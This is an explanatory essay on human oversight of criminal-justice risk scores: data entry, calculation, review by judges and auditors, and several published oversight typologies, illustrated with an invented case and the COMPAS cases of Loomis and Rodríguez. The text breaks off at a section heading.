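# Human Oversight Before and After a Criminal-Justice Risk Score: A Typology of Checkpoints

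## How a risk score is produced and where people can intervene

A risk score in criminal justice is a number or category, computed from recorded facts about a person, that estimates the chance of a future event such as a new offence. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess used data on people released on parole to identify characteristics associated with success or failure, and built a scoring tool from them. Ugwudike, in *Sentencing and risk assessment algorithms*, sees clear similarities between that tool and today's, and many current scores still work in much the same way. An official answers a fixed set of questions about a person, each answer earns points, and the total puts the person in a category, usually low, medium or high risk. Each question or data field that counts toward the score is called an item.

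Officials use risk scores at almost every stage after arrest. A judge may consult one when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial (the bail decision), and again when choosing between probation and prison. *Punishing Risk* (2018), an article in the Georgetown Law Journal, reports that scores also inform decisions about where a prison houses someone, which programmes he must complete, whether he gets parole and, increasingly, how long his sentence runs. Probation services use scores to decide what kind of supervision a person gets. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Why Inter-Rater Reliability Matters for Recidivism Risk Assessment*, a brief from the US Department of Justice, calls supervision and prison regime "low stakes" uses and reserves "high stakes" for decisions about liberty, such as bail, sentence and parole.

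A risk score describes a group. If 30 of every 100 people with a given set of answers went on to reoffend, the next person with those answers gets a score that stands for 30 per cent, and the calculation cannot show whether he belongs with the 30 or the 70. Ugwudike objects that courts use these group estimates to decide about individuals. But a judge without a score also reasons from people he has seen before, as Brookings' *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* points out. A checker can therefore establish whether the answers are true and whether the calculation followed the rules, but nobody can establish at the time whether the prediction about this person will come true.

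### One assessment from design to appeal

**Design.** Developers decide what a score will measure long before an official assesses anyone. Eaglin (2017), in *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, examined these decisions for American sentencing tools and found policy choices in all of them. Developers pick a set of people whose later history they know. They decide what counts as reoffending, and most choose arrest, including arrests that never led to a conviction. They correct or discard impossible records, such as one showing that a 27-year-old has completed a 100-year sentence. Then they choose the items and assign points to each answer. Some tools weight every item equally, and others give more points to items that predict better. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that US courts use before trial, weights its items differently. According to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019), its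 developers ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates how strongly each item is associated with the outcome, and rounded the results to make scoring easier.

Developers also set the cut-offs, the values at which a score passes from one risk category to the next. A 10 per cent chance of arrest within a year can be low, medium or high risk depending on the cut-offs, and Eaglin argues that no statistical test can determine where they belong. Lowering the cut-off for "high" risk captures more people who will reoffend, but also more who will not. It is a political question how many people who will not reoffend a society will accept in the high-risk category in order to capture more of those who will. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, warns that risk tools can remove such questions from public view.

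Almost nobody later in the process can change these choices. APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022), a rule sheet from an organisation that supports courts using the PSA, forbids courts to change the items or the points. But it tells each court system to draw up its own table linking scores to release conditions. This table produces a default recommendation, meaning the outcome that follows from the score unless a person departs from it.

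**Data entry.** A probation officer, prison official or court employee answers the tool's items for the person being assessed. Depending on the tool, the answers come from official records, a structured interview or a questionnaire the person fills in. Even tools that vendors or agencies call automated mostly depend on this manual work. The Bureau of Justice Assistance notes that the software often only adds up values that staff have interpreted and typed in. The official entering the answers sees the source material and sometimes the person, and can change any answer within the limits of the scoring manual.

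Those limits can be tight. Arizona Courts' *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) allows staff to use only administrative records, not anything the person says in an interview. If a defendant explains that he missed a hearing because he was in hospital, the assessor must still count the missed hearing but may tell the judge about the hospital. A missed hearing generally counts if the court responded to it, for instance with a warrant. There is an exception for people who were in jail or prison at the time, but none for people in hospital. Staff have to apply the same definitions that the researchers used when they built the score, because its predictions are most accurate that way. Staff can act if the record itself is wrong. For example, if the jail's database gives a man's age as 21, but his criminal history gives it as 31 and shows ten years of adult arrests, the manual directs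 them to enter 31.

**Calculation.** A computer adds up the points, or an official does it on a worksheet. APPR prohibits hand calculation of the PSA because people make mistakes. Software prevents arithmetic errors, but a mistake in the program recurs in every case, and an official who sees only the result has little to compare it with.

**Display.** Someone has also decided what the report on the person will contain. PSA reports must list the answer to each of the nine items along with the three scores. Other reports may give only a category. This administrative choice has large effects because it determines what everyone later in the process can check.

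**Professional advice.** In many courts the judge sees the score in a report. In England and Wales a probation officer interviews the convicted person and writes a pre-sentence report, which sets out the risk scores and recommends a sentence. The officer cannot change the formula but can explain the score, question it or recommend a milder sentence than it suggests. These reports appear to influence sentencing. Ugwudike cites Ministry of Justice figures showing that in 2022 courts imposed 89 per cent of the immediate prison sentences that reports proposed. This figure does not measure the score's influence, because the officer and the judge read the same file, and a serious offence will push both towards prison even without a score.

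**Decision.** The judge, parole board or prison manager then decides. According to APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the score gives judges information that "they weigh, along with other information". A decision that departs from the score's category, or from the recommendation attached to it, is an override. Brookings proposes that judges explain every override in detail, to prevent arbitrary ones. Such a rule makes it more work to depart from a recommendation than to follow it.

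Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. An official may follow a score even when the case file contradicts it, or may stop reading the file once he has the score. The law firm Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025) summarises a list of common myths from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. One myth is that automation leaves human judgement untouched; according to the summary, system outputs can nudge people towards particular decisions. Automation bias shows in cases where people follow a wrong score. A high rate of agreement with scores does not prove it, because the scores may be correct.

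**Appeal and audit.** After the decision, the person may challenge it, and an auditor may examine the tool. In *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools*, a survey of British systems, Zilka, Sargeant and Weller (2022) argue that a challenge needs a formal review procedure and enough openness for the person to understand how the result was produced. Auditors mostly examine many cases together. APPR asks courts to check continuously that staff score the PSA accurately, and to test every few years whether its predictions still hold locally. Comparing predicted with actual outcomes can reveal a badly placed cut-off, but it will rarely reveal an error in one person's record, such as a wrong date of birth.

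### Items that record facts and items that record judgements

Factual answers on a risk assessment form are easier to check than judgements. Two officials with the same file should enter the same "number of earlier convictions", and if they don't, a third can open the file and see who was right. A rating of "attitude to the offence" rests on an interview that perhaps only one official attended, so a colleague who rereads the form has nothing to compare the rating with.

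Researchers usually test judgement items by having several people rate the same case and measuring how far they agree. They often express the result as an intraclass correlation coefficient, in which 1 means complete agreement. The Bureau of Justice Assistance reports values between 0.81 and 0.94 for a Minnesota prison score, and 0.65 in another study for the LSI-R, a widely used questionnaire with more items open to interpretation. Minnesota releases about 8,000 prisoners a year, and the same brief reports an estimate that agreement of 0.60 to 0.74 there would produce over 1,000 more wrong predictions a year than a fully automated process. This estimate is extrapolated from one state's instrument, and it counts people who did not behave as forecast, not wrong entries on a form.

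The researchers propose replacing judgements with facts where possible. Instead of judging whether a prisoner is a "social isolate", assessors could record whether anyone has visited him. That answer is easy to check, but it may measure something else, since a man whose family lives far away may have no visitors and plenty of friends. Where a judgement item stays, training and sharper definitions can help. A UK government study of guidelines for assessing extremist offenders recommended both, after finding that staff in the field agreed poorly on some items on which raters in the research setting had agreed well.

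Factual items can also be scored wrongly, because records contain errors and gaps, and counting facts requires rules. The PSA, for example, counts a 20-day jail sentence served over ten weekends as a sentence of 14 days or more. A factual item therefore needs a comparison with the source and a manual that covers unusual cases, while a judgement item needs a second rater or at least written reasons. Full automation eliminates disagreement between raters, but it also removes the official who might have noticed that the record was wrong.

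### Four working terms

At an upstream checkpoint, a person supplies, verifies or corrects the data before the score is calculated. At a downstream checkpoint, a person confirms, changes or weighs the calculated score, or makes a decision based on it. The developers' choices come before both kinds of checkpoint because they set the rules for everyone rather than for a particular person.

Downstream, people can stand in two quite different relations to the output. Under validating oversight a person must confirm, correct or reject it before it takes effect. Under informing oversight the output is one consideration in a person's decision, and nobody is asked to establish whether it is correct. A judge who reads "high risk" in a report and gives it some weight is doing what informing oversight requires, even if the category is wrong. An official who signs off the same category under validating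 oversight has failed at the task. (Statisticians also speak of "validating" a tool, by which they mean comparing its predictions with later outcomes across many people. That is a form of audit.)

Oversight can be classed as validating without being effective. In English and Welsh prisons, a digital tool suggests a security category for each new prisoner, and staff review the suggestion and can change it. But the tool draws on intelligence reports that staff cannot easily verify, which makes errors hard to find. Zilka and colleagues therefore doubt that staff can challenge the category effectively.

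These are working definitions, not settled legal terms. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, finds that the EU's data-protection and AI laws both address human oversight but fall short on its qualitative aspects. In a checklist on human intervention, the EDPS (2026) treats effectiveness as a matter of design and wants organisations to define and document their oversight, and to strengthen it where the risk to people is high. The legal scholar Johann Laux makes a related distinction between overseers who can influence the initial decision and those who can only correct it afterwards.

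### An invented case

The score and the person in this example are invented. The score has five items and runs from 0 to 9 points, with 0 to 3 counting as low risk, 4 to 6 as medium and 7 to 9 as high. Martin is 29 and is awaiting sentencing for theft. He has two earlier convictions, but the police record lists one twice, under the date of the verdict and under the date of the sentence, so the probation officer who fills in the form counts three.

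| Item | Points | Without the error | As entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | under 25: 2; 25 to 34: 1; 35 or over: 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier convictions | none: 0; one or two: 1; three or more: 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Missed appointments in the past two years | none: 0; any: 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Employment | in work: 0; out of work: 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attitude to the offence | accepts responsibility: 0; partly: 1; denies it: 2 | 1 | 1 |
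| **Total** | | **5 (medium)** | **7 (high)** |

One wrong answer moved Martin from medium to high risk because his other answers had already brought him near the cut-off. If the officer had found that he fully accepted responsibility, the same error would have left him at 6 points, in the medium category. Whether the factual error changes his risk category therefore depends on a subjective judgement about his attitude.

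The officer is best placed to catch the mistake. She has the police record open, so she could notice that two of the three entries carry the same case number and correct the answer in seconds. She also heard Martin talk about the theft, so she alone can explain why she rated his attitude as she did. But if the form does not show her the running total, she cannot tell that this answer matters more than the others.

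Suppose a second probation officer writes the report for the court and sees the completed form. He can notice that Martin is one point over the cut-off, which is a good reason to check the answers again. If the court file lists two convictions and the form lists three, he can spot the mismatch and send the form back. The attitude rating is much harder to check. He sees a 1, and unless his colleague wrote down her reasons, he must accept it or interview Martin again. Martin could point out the false conviction at once if he were given a copy of the answers.

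The judge sees the words "high risk". She may find them odd for a man with two convictions, and she is free to give them little weight. She cannot tell whether they result from a wrong entry, a harsh rating or something in Martin's life that the file leaves out, and she cannot see from the category that he scored 7 rather than 9. She might trust her own reading of the case and impose a community sentence. That decision would be sound, but the score would remain uncorrected, and the form would still say "high" when the probation service decides how often Martin must report.

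## Published typologies of human oversight

Neither the probation officer who entered Martin's false conviction nor the judge, who saw only the words "high risk", caught the error. Suppose an auditor finds the duplicate in the system's logs a year later. All three people could do something about such an error, but the researchers and authorities who classify human oversight disagree about which of them counts as an overseer, and the officer is the hardest to classify. They use different criteria, including how often a person acts, at what stage, whether the computer needs the person's answer, and whether the person could have changed the result.

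### In, on and out of the loop

The most familiar labels describe how often a person acts. Someone in the loop takes part in every case, while someone on the loop supervises the running system and steps in only when necessary. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) lists two more labels, "out of the loop" for systems that run without human input and "in command" for people who determine at a higher level what the system does. "Over the loop" is used more loosely, mostly for a supervisor who can take control when something goes wrong, and it overlaps with "on the loop".

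By this standard, the probation officer is in the loop, because the tool cannot produce a score until she has answered the items. The judge, who also acts in every case, is in the loop too. An auditor would be on the loop if he could halt the tool while courts were using it, but not if he only read the logs a year later. The officials who drew up the table linking scores to release conditions are in command.

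The labels are useful for planning staffing levels, since a person who must act in every case needs time for each one. They are much less useful for finding errors, because the officer who determines the score's inputs has the same label as the judge who sees only the result. A judge who simply follows the score is also labeled "in the loop," just like one who reads the whole file.

### What the computer needs from a person

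To draw sharper distinctions, Chiodo and colleagues use computability theory, the mathematical study of which problems a machine can solve. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine, a computer that can pause partway, put a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. They propose that the person in a human-in-the-loop system is the oracle. They call a question to that person a real query if the computation can branch at that point and more than one final result is still possible. They do not count the power to press a stop button as a real query.

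One published typology distinguishes three set-ups by the number of real queries the computer sends to a person. Under trivial monitoring there are none, and the person can let the computer finish or halt it but cannot alter the result. Under endpoint action the computer does its work, sends exactly one real query and outputs the person's answer as its result. Under involved interaction it sends more than one, with no limit fixed in advance, and the work passes back and forth between them.

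These set-ups correspond to established mathematical ideas. Problem A reduces to problem B if a machine could solve A by consulting someone who can solve B. Endpoint action is a many-one reduction, in which the machine consults the solver once, at the end, and must return the answer unchanged. Involved interaction is a Turing reduction, which allows any number of consultations. Under trivial monitoring, the machine computes a total function, so it reaches a result for every input without consulting anyone.

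A route planner can illustrate the difference between trivial monitoring, endpoint action and involved interaction. If a driver enters a start and a destination, gets one route and can only take it or ignore it, that is trivial monitoring. If the planner offers the fastest route and the most economical one and she picks, that is an endpoint action. If she types that she wants to visit her brother, and the planner asks when and with whom and then suggests the train, that is involved interaction.

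Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction where it is feasible, because every extra question gives the person another chance to use her own judgement or notice a fault. But nobody may be able to tell afterwards whose contribution caused a bad result. A paper form makes this easier, because if the log shows that the officer typed "3", an auditor can trace the error to her entry.

The judge performs an endpoint action when she turns the computer's category into a sentence. But if she considers only the category and always imposes the sentence that goes with it, a computer could do her part too, and the set-up amounts to trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues interpret a European court ruling on credit scores this way. The lender's staff appeared to make the final decision, but they considered only the score.

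It is less clear how the scheme applies to the probation officer. On their account, the driver who types in a start and a destination has no input to the calculation. An officer who types in answers would then only be setting the problem, and oversight would begin after she had finished. But they also count as a query any point at which "human judgment on values and data enters the computation", and a rating of Martin's attitude is certainly a judgement. The scheme might therefore cover rating his attitude but not copying the number of convictions onto the same form.

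If all the officer's answers count as queries, the set-up falls between endpoint action and involved interaction. It is not involved interaction because the number of queries is fixed before she starts, and it is not quite endpoint action because the computer still has to add up the points. A computer that asks a predetermined list of questions could instead ask one question with every combination of answers as an option. Martin's five items allow 108 combinations, so in principle the officer could pick one line from a list of 108. With 20 yes-or-no questions, the list would have over a million lines. Chiodo and colleagues use that example to warn that two mathematically equivalent set-ups can still be very different for a human being. They set such intermediate cases aside, although a risk score built on a fixed questionnaire is one of them.

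The auditor takes no part in the computation, because it has ended by the time he opens the log. He may get the program changed before the next case, but the scheme describes only a single run.

Knowing what a person can do to a computation doesn't tell anyone whether she will do it well, so Chiodo and colleagues add five categories of failure:

- The AI component can fail, for instance on unexpected inputs.
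- The workflow can give the person too little time or power.
- The interface can present incomplete or incomprehensible output.
- The person can be tired, biased or afraid to intervene.
- Outside pressures, such as unreasonable laws, can defeat an otherwise sound arrangement.

They illustrate the categories with accidents, among them the Notre-Dame fire of 2019, where the alarm system used no AI. The alarm sent the word "fire" but no exact location to an employee on his third day on the job. A guard climbed the stairs of the wrong building, and over half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade. A judge who reads "high risk" without the answers behind it is in much the same position as that employee, with a warning but no way to locate its source. These accounts show how failures can combine, but there are too few of them to show how common each kind is.

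### Stages of a system's life

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) distinguishes oversight before an organisation puts a system into use, in real time while the system operates, and after it has produced a decision. The paper concentrates on real-time oversight because an operator can still intervene before the output takes effect.

This typology has a clear place for the auditor, after the decision, and also for the developers who chose the items and cut-offs. The officer and the judge both work in real time, but the officer may not count as an overseer. The EDPS defines oversight as monitoring a system's operations, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene, and there is no decision to evaluate while the officer is filling in the form.

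The stage at which people review a decision determines which errors they can still correct. Where there are too many cases to check, reviewers may examine a sample after the decisions have taken effect. By then an error may already have harmed someone, who may never learn of it if their case is not sampled. The EDPS therefore recommends closer sampling where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. For a risk score, auditors could sample extra cases from just above a cut-off, where Martin's score fell.

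Earlier in the process, a second person can check the work of the first, which is known as the four-eyes principle. The second person can review a finished judgement, or both can judge the case without seeing each other's answer. A review is enough for the number of convictions, but independent ratings suit the attitude item better, because a colleague who has already seen a "1" may find reasons to agree with it.

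Reviewers who rarely find an error stop looking for one. Some X-ray screening software inserts images of fake threats at unpredictable intervals and shows screeners whether they caught each one. A probation service could test its reviewers similarly, with practice files that contain a duplicate conviction.

In this literature, "upstream" already refers to decisions about a whole system rather than to data entry. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha argues that oversight must also take place "at the upstream level", meaning the design and implementation phase, when officials and programmers translate legal rules into code. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, places the "upstream stage" even earlier, when the public could help decide which uses of algorithms are worth exploring. The officer who enters Martin's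 convictions acts after both of these stages but before the score is produced, and her decision affects one person.

### Who could have changed the result

Johann Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who influence the initial decision, from second-degree overseers, who correct it afterwards. Only first-degree overseers have what he calls counterfactual influence, meaning that the initial decision might have been different if they had acted differently. Laux's examples of first-degree overseers are doctors, judges and the moderators who decide whether a post stays on Facebook. The Oversight Board is second-degree because it hears appeals against the moderators' decisions. In 2022, it restored a cartoon that Facebook had removed.

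The distinction can matter for liability, because a person who helped make a decision may bear a different responsibility from one who failed to correct it. The auditor is clearly second-degree, and Laux counts the judge as first-degree. But if the officer had noticed the repeated case number, Martin would have scored 5 points instead of 7 and the judge would have read "medium". This counterfactual influence makes the officer first-degree too, so Laux's criterion does not separate her from the judge.

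Treating the score rather than the sentence as the initial output would separate the officer from the judge, but only by excluding the judge from the classification, which contradicts Laux's own placement of judges. The officer could have changed the score and the judge could not, so she is not first-degree. She is not second-degree either, because she does not correct the score.

The broader reading, by contrast, admits too many people. A developer who sets the cut-off for "high" at 7 rather than 8 has changed Martin's category, just as the officer did. Laux recognizes this problem and would decide case by case whether developers have oversight duties.

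Putting the officer and the judge in one class causes practical problems. Laux points out that a doctor who uses a medical system and an auditor who examines it need different skills, and so do the officer and the judge, though both are first-degree. The officer needs the scoring manual and enough time to compare case numbers, while the judge needs to know how many people in the "high" category went on to reoffend and how close Martin was to the cut-off. A course for "first-degree overseers" would have to teach two different jobs. The colleague who reviews the officer's completed form before the hearing is also hard to classify. He corrects an existing score but acts before the sentence, so he is second-degree for the score and first-degree for the sentence. The classification works only if it specifies which output it refers to.

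None of these criteria establishes whether a person can oversee effectively. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions for that: the power to make a relevant change, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and intentions that fit the role. They argue that the first three together make someone morally responsible, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus the right intentions.

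This test shows differences that Laux's does not. The officer can correct an answer but may not know how much it affects the score. The judge has full power over the sentence but knows very little about the score. The auditor may know the results of thousands of cases but have no authority to reopen Martin's. Sterz and colleagues also define oversight more narrowly than Laux. They include reversing faulty decisions and adjusting a system's parameters but exclude monitoring its performance, so an auditor who only measures error rates is an overseer for Laux but not for them.

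### Green's survey of oversight policies

Policymakers often require human oversight without asking whether people can provide it. Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty-three were proposed or enacted laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned controversial American risk scores, either in criminal justice or for child-welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. He defines "human oversight" as human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific prediction or decision. His example is a judge who decides whether to follow a pretrial score's recommendation. That definition excludes the officer and the auditor.

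He groups the documents by how much they demand of the human. Twenty, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by a computer, and twelve of these also let people request human review of the result. Fourteen, including all ten about the American scores, stress human discretion. The remaining seven require "meaningful" human input. None defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that the person must be free to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must consider all the relevant information.

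Green's first objection is that people cannot do what these policies ask. An agency can get around a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Officials with real discretion tend to depart from algorithms in the wrong cases. He also expects little from "meaningful" oversight, because studies have found that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. He sees a deeper reason for these failures, which is that governments adopt algorithms because they expect them to predict better than officials do, and then ask the same officials to judge the predictions.

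The second objection is that oversight policies make bad tools seem legitimate and shift the blame to the staff who use them. Detroit police arrested a man after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The companies that supplied the technology and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Courts can also make a tool seem legitimate. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score at sentencing, provided that it did not determine the sentence, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it anyway. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them.

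His alternative is institutional oversight, in two stages. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing. Some uses would be forbidden. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the computer can do most of the decision-making. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the mixed cases, people should also decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them. Sentencing needs a lot of discretion, so under this scheme even a trustworthy score would need such evidence. The agency would test the combination of person and algorithm first with lay people and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring it in use.

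In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green models this stage on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

The objection about human ability applies most strongly to the judge, who has to assess a prediction, and much less to the officer. When she compares three entries with their case numbers, she is checking a fact that the tool cannot check, because it receives only the number 3. She can still make mistakes when tired or rushed, but she is not trying to predict better than the tool, so she does not face the mismatch that Green describes. His objection about blame and legitimacy still applies to her in full. An agency could cite careful data entry to defend a bad score just as easily as it cites judicial discretion, and could blame her when the score turns out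 wrong.

### Laux's answer: institutionalised distrust

Laux agrees with Green that the problem lies in how institutions organise oversight, and that authorities should test whether it works. But he thinks the evidence on human bias is still too debatable and too dependent on the setting to support a general verdict on overseers. He proposes assuming that any overseer may fail and designing their roles accordingly. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions, for instance through elections and independent courts.

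In Laux's analysis, overseers may lack competence, or they may have false incentives, such as a lack of time or an interest in pleasing someone. He combines these two problems with his two degrees of oversight in a four-cell matrix. The people in Martin's case could fill it as follows.

| | First-degree: could have changed the initial decision | Second-degree: can only correct it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
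| **Lack of competence** | The officer does not know how to count a repeated entry; the judge does not know how often "high-risk" people reoffend | The auditor lacks the statistical training to recognise a badly placed cut-off |
| **False incentives** | The officer has too many forms to finish; the judge fears blame if Martin reoffends | The auditor hopes that the developer will hire him again |

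Laux proposes six principles to address these problems, and the EDPS presents them as one practical approach to oversight. Three of the principles address all four cells. Justification requires an authority to give reasons for using a system and evidence that its overseers are able to do the job. Under justiciability and accountability, the people affected can challenge a decision, and overseers may have to answer for their failures. Transparency lets the public find out whether the human involvement is real and how well overseers did in tests.

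Periodical mandates are meant for auditors. If a different firm takes over every few years, auditors have less reason to please the developer but also less time to learn how the system works. Another principle, the limited competence of institutions, keeps any one oversight body from accumulating too much power. Laux suggests having several bodies with comparable expertise check or compete with each other.

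The sixth principle is collective decision-making, which makes it harder for one person's motives to determine the result. It may also improve accuracy, because individual errors can cancel out. But Laux notes that two people are almost always too few for this and that groups sometimes amplify their members' errors. If a second officer also rated Martin's attitude, the ratings would show whether the two officers disagreed, but not who was right.

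Laux acknowledges that the principles help more reliably with false incentives than with lack of competence, and that rotating auditors may even reduce competence. Most of them therefore don't directly answer Green's first objection, which is mainly about competence. Only the principle of justification does, and in it Laux largely adopts Green's own demand for evidence. He warns, however, that while researchers can count deaths and injuries, they must agree on what a fair sentence is before they can measure whether oversight made sentences fairer. He also regards human control of technology as the essence of oversight, so for him a comparison of error rates isn't enough to justify or reject it.

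The EDPS questions whether distrust between colleagues achieves much in organisations whose unwritten norms are skewed, since the colleagues may all share the same bias. It also reports research by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, including experiments with 1,400 professionals on recruitment and lending decisions. Participants were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A second official from the same office might well repeat the first one's mistake.

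### A taxonomy of tools

In RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026), Warren, Ballard and Anderson classify tools rather than people. They searched academic literature, policy documents and practitioners' reports for uses of AI in American policing, courts, prisons and community supervision, and sorted them by function into five groups: risk assessment and prediction; surveillance, monitoring and identification; analysis and decision support; operations and case management; and training, treatment and services. Martin's score is in the first group whether an officer is filling in the form, a judge is reading the result or an auditor is checking the log.

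The taxonomy helps an authority decide how much oversight a tool needs. Warren and colleagues see the greatest risks of unequal treatment in high-stakes functions such as pretrial and sentencing decisions, especially where tools rely on past arrests and charges. They want strict rules for these functions and lighter ones for software that schedules hearings. They also advise agencies not to expand the use of risk scores before they have reliable audits, human oversight and ways for people to get redress. A probation service could use this advice to justify spending more on oversight of its risk score than of its scheduling software, but it would still have to decide whether to fund oversight by the officer, the judge or the auditor.

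They also cite a scale of autonomy that runs from level 0, where the user makes every decision and the AI is only a tool, to level 4, where the system acts without human intervention. A score that a judge reads and that is calculated by adding up five answers is at or near the bottom. But a judge may follow a simple sum as readily as the output of a far more autonomous system, so a score's level on this scale is a poor measure of its influence.

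According to RAND, the task force that commissioned the taxonomy has produced a separate framework, *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice*, which guides practitioners and policymakers through evaluating, deploying and overseeing AI tools.

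## COMPAS and TIGER: a score a judge may weigh and a score that bars parole

The score in the Wisconsin sentencing case that Green criticises was COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. A company then called Northpointe designed it to help corrections staff place people, supervise them and plan their treatment. Judges and parole boards began using it later. Louisiana's TIGER score also began as an aid to treatment. A judge can disregard a COMPAS score, but since 2024 a Louisiana prisoner whose TIGER score is above "low" cannot get parole, whatever the parole board thinks.

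### How COMPAS gets its answers

An official fills in the COMPAS form from a person's criminal file and an interview. Some answers, such as the number of earlier arrests, come from records, and some are the official's impressions. Others come from the person, who may have to state his usual school grades or how hard he finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The software turns the answers into several scores. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, decided in July 2016, describes a report with three bars, each on a scale from one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violent reoffending.

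Northpointe has published the kind of sum behind the violence scale, though not the weights (w) in it:

violence score = (w₁ × history of violence) + (w₂ × history of non-compliance) + (w₃ × problems with work and education) − (w₄ × age) − (w₅ × age at first arrest)

A wrong answer changes the sum by the size of the mistake multiplied by that answer's weight. A man whose form overstates his history of violence knows the sum is too high, but he cannot tell whether the mistake raised him two levels on the ten-point scale or none, because Northpointe treats the weights as a trade secret.

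Checking the criminal file will reveal a wrong arrest count, and the person interviewed can correct his own answers, though he may have reasons to slant them. The official's impressions are as hard to check as the rating of Martin's attitude. California's prison department questioned this part of the process in a study it published in 2007, which found no sound evidence that different evaluators rated the same person consistently. But the department's final report in 2010 called COMPAS reliable. The general scale met the conventional standard for predictive accuracy, but the violence scale did not.

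Wisconsin's corrections department expected its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10 per cent of cases, and encouraged them to override it in those cases.

### Glenn Rodríguez finds a wrong answer

*When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler in The New York Times, describes the case of Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in upstate New York. The parole board turned him down in 2016 despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. Wexler attributes the denial to a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez found an error in one of the inputs, which Wexler does not identify. He did not know how much weight the input carried, so he could not explain what difference the error made, and he could not persuade anyone to correct it. In 2017 he returned to the board with the same score and argued for parole in spite of it. The board agreed, and he left prison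 in mid-May.

The official filling in the form could have corrected the mistake before the score was calculated. After that, the board could only decide how much weight to give the score. It released Rodríguez, but the false answer stayed on the form.

Wexler blames trade secrecy and argues in a longer article, *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, that developers should have no privilege to withhold trade secrets in criminal proceedings. Disclosure would certainly help someone who thinks the formula is wrong. A person with one false answer needs less, because whether the answer is true does not depend on its weight. Rodríguez needed an official with a duty to enter the right answer and run the software again. The prison could have done this, and the new score would have shown the effect of the mistake without revealing any weights.

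It is hard to say how much the score counted in 2016. New York's commissioners can depart from COMPAS in either direction, and *Toward a Fairer Parole Process* (Heller, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports cases in which they refused parole to people with low scores. In 90 per cent of the interviews in its sample, the board based a refusal at least partly on the original crime. Wexler's short article argues for disclosure and does not give the board's full reasons. But the board released Rodríguez with the same score he'd had a year earlier, so the score cannot have bound it.

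### How the judge used COMPAS in Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, charged Eric Loomis with five offences after a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied any part in the shooting and said he had only driven the car afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing from a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement the court dismissed the other three, but the judge could still consider them when sentencing him.

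The judge ordered a presentence report, which came with a COMPAS assessment attached. Loomis rated high on all three of its risk measures. The attachment listed 21 questions about his past and their answers, which included 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. The report also included a warning that risk scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether someone goes to prison.

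The prosecutor asked the judge to use the score anyway. At the hearing, the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "high risk to the community". The judge ruled out probation because the crime was serious and because Loomis's criminal history, record under supervision and risk assessment all suggested he was extremely likely to reoffend. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

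Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that the judge did not know whether the software had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge denied the request, explaining that he had used the score to corroborate what the other facts suggested and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it.

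On appeal, Loomis argued that using the score had violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. A defendant is entitled to a sentence based on accurate information, and Loomis could not check the formula because it was secret. A defendant is also entitled to an individual sentence, but COMPAS makes predictions about groups. Loomis also objected that the software took his sex into account.

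The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, it said Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge and could check the 21 answers against his own history. Defendants in earlier cases had won because judges relied on material the defendants never saw. On individual sentencing, the court accepted that letting a score determine the sentence would raise a constitutional problem, but thought that a score considered alongside other evidence gives the judge a fuller picture of the person. It also found that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

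### The limits and the written warnings

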